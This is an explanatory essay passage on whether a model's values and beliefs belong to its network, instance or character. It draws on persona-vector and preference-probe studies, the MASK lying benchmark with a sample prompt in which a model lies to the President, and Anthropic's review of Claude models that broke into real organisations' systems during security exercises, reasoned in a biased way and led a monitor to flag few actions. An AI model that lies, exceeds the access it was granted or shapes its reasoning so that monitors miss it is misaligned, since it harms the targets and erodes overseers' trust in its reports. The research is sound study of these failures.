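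Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moving the activations along one of these directions brings out the trait. Training data, a system prompt and a few examples in the conversation can all shift a model along the same direction, so researchers can measure a character the same way whether a prompt or training created it.

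Training on bad code could affect answers on other subjects without involving a character if the network has a single representation of good and bad, and the training shifted it towards bad. But the "evil" vector includes features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which sounds more like a description of a person than a judgement that something is bad. The model that learned old bird names and began to answer as though it were the nineteenth century is even harder to explain as a shift from good to bad.

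However, these experiments mainly show how values change, not whether the network or a character has them. When a person becomes cynical, many of their values may change together, and we still say the values are theirs. Someone who thinks the network has values could say that Betley's training gave it worse ones. To tell the network's values from a character's, researchers need the same network, with its weights unchanged, to play two characters with different values.

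### One direction, opposite preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and had it choose which to do. The 6,000 tasks ranged from mathematics problems and stories to harmful requests. Without a persona prompt, the model chose as the Assistant. The researchers used Mazeika's method to turn its choices into utilities.

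They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the network's activations at the end of the request. It works like a truth probe, except that its prediction is the total itself, not converted to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers call the probe's list of weights the preference vector. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87. When they left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlation was still 0.83.

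For the main experiment, they paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. They supplied a reply that carried out each request, as though the model had written it, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. They did this once for the Assistant and once with a prompt that began "You are Damien Kross" and described a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

As a control, they trained a similar probe on a separate model that only turns text into a list of numbers. If the words of the conversation were enough to explain the result, this probe should have reversed too. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average score for harmless ones:

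| Character | Preference vector in Gemma | Probe on the separate text model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

When Gemma played the Assistant, its preference vector scored harmless tasks well above harmful ones. When Gemma played Damien Kross, the vector scored harmful tasks higher, although the researchers had trained the vector only on the Assistant's choices. The control probe's gap between harmless and harmful tasks shrank but didn't reverse. A prompt for the Aura persona also reduced the gap in Gemma's preference vector without reversing it, so a persona prompt isn't by itself enough to cause the reversal.

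The vector also partly predicted what each character would choose. Damien's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only predicted the Assistant's preferences should have got his slightly backwards. The vector's predictions instead had a weak positive correlation of 0.24 with his utilities, accounting for about 6% of the variation. For all six personas tested, the vector predicted the persona's utilities better than the Assistant's own utilities would have.

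Changing the activations also changed what Gemma chose. The researchers added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. As they varied the size and direction of the change, the chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1% to 99%. This worked nearly as well with the other personas, and it could make Damien choose a helpful task. The vector therefore doesn't just measure how well the model is obeying its persona prompt. In open conversation, the same change made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but didn't make the Assistant measurably more evil.

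The direction seems to work somewhat like the word "good". A kind person and a cruel one can both call what they favour "good", although they favour opposite things. On this reading, the network provides a way to represent what is favoured, and the active character determines what is favoured. The aversion to harmful tasks would then belong to the Assistant, since the aversion reverses when the model plays Damien, even though the weights stay the same.

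If a single agent behind the mask played every persona, its own preferences might show through in all of them. The researchers looked for this by training a probe on one persona and applying it to another. The probe's predictions were biased towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. After the researchers accounted for this bias, the predictions resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than they resembled those of a persona who loves mathematics. They found no clear sign of a preference common to all the personas. This is evidence against an agent whose own preferences affect every persona, but the test wouldn't detect an agent that plays each persona faithfully.

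Not all networks may work like this. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank under the evil persona but never reversed, and adding the vector didn't control the model's choices. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, a probe trained on the Assistant predicted almost nothing about its choices (r = −0.10). But in a smaller Llama model, probes carried over to eleven characters created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small network may have to use the same representation for several characters, while a larger one can represent them separately. In both cases, preferences would differ from character to character.

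It's harder to tell whether Gemma had stopped favouring harmless tasks altogether while it played Damien. The researchers found several other directions that predicted its ordinary choices, and they don't claim theirs is unique. One of the others might still mark harmless tasks as better, much as Sturgeon's team found separate directions for what is true and for what Darwin would accept. If such a direction also affected what the model did, we could reasonably say that the Assistant, or the network, was only acting the part.

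### Whether honesty survives a role

The preference vector is also relevant to the honesty of a model that plays Darwin. Although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks, it scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. When a prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by 1.84 standard deviations. The probe on the separate text model also reversed when that model was told it must always lie, so the words of the prompt may explain part of this result. But nothing in the result suggests that the network still favours truth when its character doesn't.

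Darwin is honest, though, and his honesty may come from the Assistant. The model fine-tuned to play him usually gave way when challenged about the aether, but defended most claims that were true. It may have been using modern knowledge without any concern for honesty, or it may have kept a reluctance to insist on falsehoods while playing the role. Researchers could test this by asking Darwin for dangerous advice that was standard in 1882, and comparing his response to a user who is writing a play with his response to one who has just swallowed something poisonous. A model that values honesty or the user's safety should treat the two users differently, even if it stays in character.

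The coin-toss experiment suggested that some of the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. According to Marks and colleagues, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also refused to write instructions for making anthrax when continuing a document outside a chat, and changed the subject every time. This refusal doesn't depend on which character is speaking, so it is one of the better candidates for a value of the network. It could also be a filter, added by post-training, that blocks one kind of text without serving any goal. If the network valued preventing an attack, we would expect it to do more, such as writing a warning into the document.

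### Training a character

Anthropic tries to give Claude values by describing a character. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its general Claude models, which it uses in training. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while this one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some dangerous cases. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character that post-training can draw out. They worry that a network otherwise learns what AIs are like from characters such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. They cite experiments by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

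Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) also suggests that character matters. Training older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. Training them on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits.

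A habit of giving good advice wouldn't by itself make a model behave better, any more than it would a person. So the advice training must have changed something more general. It may have produced a character who cares about doing right, or the model may already have had a desire to behave well and learned more from the training about what is right. The direct training seems to have produced something closer to a habit, since its effect didn't extend beyond cases like those in the test.

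In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This may be compatible with emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change in training has wide effects, if training favours the characters most likely to give the training replies. To use invented numbers, suppose a decent character gives a good reply 99% of the time, and a character who only wants to pass the test gives it 95% of the time. Training on that reply hardly favours one over the other. Now suppose a decent character would sabotage a user's code one time in a thousand, and a malicious one half the time. Training on a single act of sabotage then favours the malicious character by 500 to 1. If training does work this way, developers need examples in which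 a good character and a merely obedient one would act differently.

### Values with exceptions

Claude could still have values despite narrow results like these, because human values also have exceptions. Someone who values honesty may bluff at poker, and a patient teacher may be short with salesmen. We still say that someone has the value if something else they believe or want explains the exception. The poker player, for example, thinks that bluffing is part of the game and deceives only people who have agreed to it.

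An assistant that writes a villain's lies for a novel can have a similar excuse. But a school essay gives no one a reason to rank preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death. If Claude was expressing its own preferences there, this looks more like inconsistency than an exception. It would still be too strict to conclude that Claude doesn't value human life, since the models in that study ranked outcomes in much the same broad order in every context. A value can be real without having an exact strength, and few people could say how much money a life is worth and give the same answer next week.

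No such explanation applies to the change from the Assistant to Damien Kross. If one thing had both sets of preferences, a few sentences in a prompt would be enough to switch it from preferring to help people to preferring to hurt them. It makes more sense to ascribe the preferences to two characters, unless the Assistant is only pretending to be Damien. In that case, with two characters, Damien's cruelty is at most a desire, not a value, because it disappears when the conversation ends. A fine-tuned persona that is cruel in every conversation more plausibly values cruelty.

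*Where is the Mind?* discusses a similar consideration, Register's argument that an entity needs fairly coherent desires or values to have coherent interests. By that standard, a network that can play both characters is a poor candidate for having most of the values we see in its conversations, and the Assistant is a better one. The refusal to write about anthrax may be an exception, because it doesn't seem to depend on the Assistant being the writer.

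## How the choice of level changes judgements of lying and misconduct

To lie is to say something one believes to be false in order to get someone else to believe it. Accusing a chatbot of lying therefore assumes that something holds a belief that the chatbot's words contradict. The accusation may be true of a character but false of the network that produces its words. This matters because companies now publish figures for how often their models lie.

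Deception is broader than lying in one way, since a true but misleading remark can deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. The deceiver must therefore have a goal and a view of what the other person thinks.

### How MASK finds a lie

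Researchers used to measure honesty by checking whether a model's answers were true, but a model can give a false answer because it is mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate the two. Their test works like this:

1. Choose a claim with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. Give the model a reason to get it wrong, for example by asking for a press statement that would benefit from the false answer.
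3. Ask about the claim three times without that pressure. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, also ask two related questions. If the answers fit together, count them as the model's belief.
4. Use another language model to work out what each reply asserts, and compare the reply given under pressure with the belief.

Ren and colleagues count a mismatch as a lie. Their definition of lying also requires an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the situations instead of checking for it in each reply.

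In 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power knew more but weren't more honest. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK* uses 500 unpublished examples, and the models on it now lie in about 4% to 58% of them.

That share includes evasive replies and cases where the model had no stable belief, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total. Suppose two models are tested on 100 claims, and each contradicts a third of its beliefs. The first has stable beliefs about 90 of the claims, so it lies 30 times and scores 70% for honesty. The second has stable beliefs about only 60, which gives it fewer to contradict, so it lies 20 times and scores 80%.

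The test also relies on more than one holder of beliefs. For the claim about mammoths, the testers elicit the belief and the statement in different contexts, so comparing them makes sense only if the belief belongs to the model, or at least carries over between contexts. But in 27% of the unpublished examples, the relevant facts are in the system prompt and the testers ask no separate questions. Any belief about those facts must belong to the instance, the thread or the character.

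### One false statement at three levels

Smith and colleagues discuss a MASK prompt of this kind. It casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether there has been a breach and whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were all secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. Whether it was a lie depends on who said it:

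- The network has no belief about these documents, because its weights store nothing about an invented incident. It can't have lied about them.
- The instance has read the prompt. If it takes the situation to be real, it has lied to the President. If it takes the prompt as a request for fiction, it has lied no more than a novelist does.
- The character knows about the incident and wants the President to think that all is well. In the story, he is lying.

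Some evidence suggests that the instance was writing fiction. Gemini's reply described the agent snapping to attention and controlling his expression. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, most rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed that an AI researcher had written them. However, a model may not have suspected this until someone asked.

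Ren and colleagues checked their method by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with their verdicts in 83.6% of cases. But a novelist would also admit that a character's statement was false, so we can't tell from this agreement whether GPT-4o was lying or writing fiction.

The verdicts are reversed when the model plays Darwin. The character is sincere when he says he has never heard of DNA, but this contradicts what the same model says in other conversations, so a comparison between contexts would count it as a lie.

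Role-play is a much worse excuse when the listener doesn't know about it. Suppose a shop's hidden prompt tells a model to play a cheerful salesman and mentions that a heater has been recalled. A customer asks about recalls, and the model says there haven't been any. The customer hasn't agreed to take part in a story, and the instance has no reason to think they have.

The choice of level can also affect a company's published figures. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which a model knowingly makes false statements that it intends others to believe, and uses MASK to measure it. According to the online post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company set a 50% limit on dishonesty and then released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI later stopped counting replies in which the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. With that change,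 the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* 1.90%.

These are different models, and xAI also trains its models to be honest, so the new grading may not account for most of the drop. The new grading moves the test from what the character believes towards what the instance believes. That seems right for a test of honesty, but the grader now has to decide whether the model knows it is playing a role, which is another judgement about belief.

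### Changed beliefs and reflexes

A prompt can also change what an instance believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie. The difference between the two prompts is better evidence of a changed belief than Gemini's persistence alone, since Berczi and colleagues found that models may keep claiming to be Lord Voldemort when asked to step out of the role.

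Some deceptive behaviour may involve no relevant belief. A stick insect fools birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly isn't fooled, habit is the better explanation.

Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. An instance might do this to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it might have a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. If it is a habit, training has selected the wording much as evolution selected the insect's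 shape, and no instance is trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

### What Claude believed during the break-ins

Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to judge than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. In 2026 Anthropic had to judge four Claude models that had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

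Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it was based solely on what Claude said it believed. The new assessment also used reruns with edited evidence, tools that translate activations into words, and the answers the models gave when researchers interrupted a copy of the run with questions.

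The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the internet as simulated. Researchers showed each piece of output from the incident, by itself, to other instances of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. The instance in the incident had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The model can therefore recognise output from real systems, but this instance may not have done so during the incident.

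The reruns are better evidence about the instance. At one decision point, the model said the systems might be real in about 11% of reruns, which rose to 88% when signs that they were real were added. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. When the output explicitly said that the model had reached the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

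So the belief that everything was simulated doesn't explain the attack well, since weakening that belief made little difference to what the model did. A better explanation is that the instance would stop only if it was certain of doing real harm, like a driver who brakes only once he is sure that the shape in the road is a person. Anthropic calls this recklessness. Recklessness requires only that the instance thought real harm was possible, not that it believed the systems were real.

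Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that its surroundings were real. Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers to researchers' questions acknowledged that it might affect real systems, but the share fell to about 15% as the run went on. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note (27% versus 13%). Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest.

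Even so, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translated activations described them as real, but these translations can contain fabrications. The evidence fits motivated reasoning at least as well as it fits lying.

Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have had different beliefs. When questioned, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Its answers and behaviour therefore both suggest that it believed it had permission. Anthropic still considers it reckless because it almost never checked.

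A third model, used only for research inside Anthropic, broke into another organisation's system but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Because the reruns so rarely stopped in that window, the model doesn't deserve much trust, even though the original instance deserves some credit for stopping.

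One could also say that Claude was playing an attacker in an exercise, but whether that excuses its conduct depends on what the instance believed. It would be a good excuse inside a simulation, though not if the instance had reason to think the targets were real.

Taking a model's stated beliefs at face value can also make monitoring worse. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

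### Whether to talk about belief at all

Smith and colleagues think it is hard to discuss strategic deception without ascribing beliefs, because something with no beliefs can't set out to mislead anyone. They adopt Dennett's view for practical purposes, but find it harder to apply to a language model than to an animal. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we may not know what a language model wants or believes. They grant that researchers could instead measure only behaviour, such as whether a model acts differently when it is more obvious that someone is testing it.

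In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on comparisons with people. They used a program to find sentences where "he" or "she" would replace a system's name more naturally than "it". Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of abstracts about language models with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% to 48%.

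They think such language has often been useful and don't want to ban it, but they worry that it narrows the solutions researchers consider. If we think of a flattering chatbot as a servile person, for example, we may try to fix it with prompts about independence and overlook other causes. They warn deception researchers against assuming that a model intends to deceive, and against treating what one instance does in one context as a trait of the whole model. They suggest studying the training data and the effects of post-training instead. They also recommend describing deception as role-play. They think this comparison with people is more precise.

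The research model that stopped once but usually carried on when rerun is good evidence for their warning about traits. Some of Anthropic's most useful findings can also be stated without mentioning belief. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A developer can conclude that reminders should be repeated, whatever the model believes.

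However, attributing a belief to Opus 4.7 helps predict its behaviour as well as summarise the results. If the model attacked because it thought it had permission, then other evidence that it lacked permission, such as a letter from the company's lawyer, should stop it too. A list of past reruns doesn't by itself predict that. The July explanation of Mythos 5 also predicted that the attacks would become rarer as the evidence of a real target grew stronger, but in the reruns they became rarer only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they could still test whether a particular belief explained what it did.
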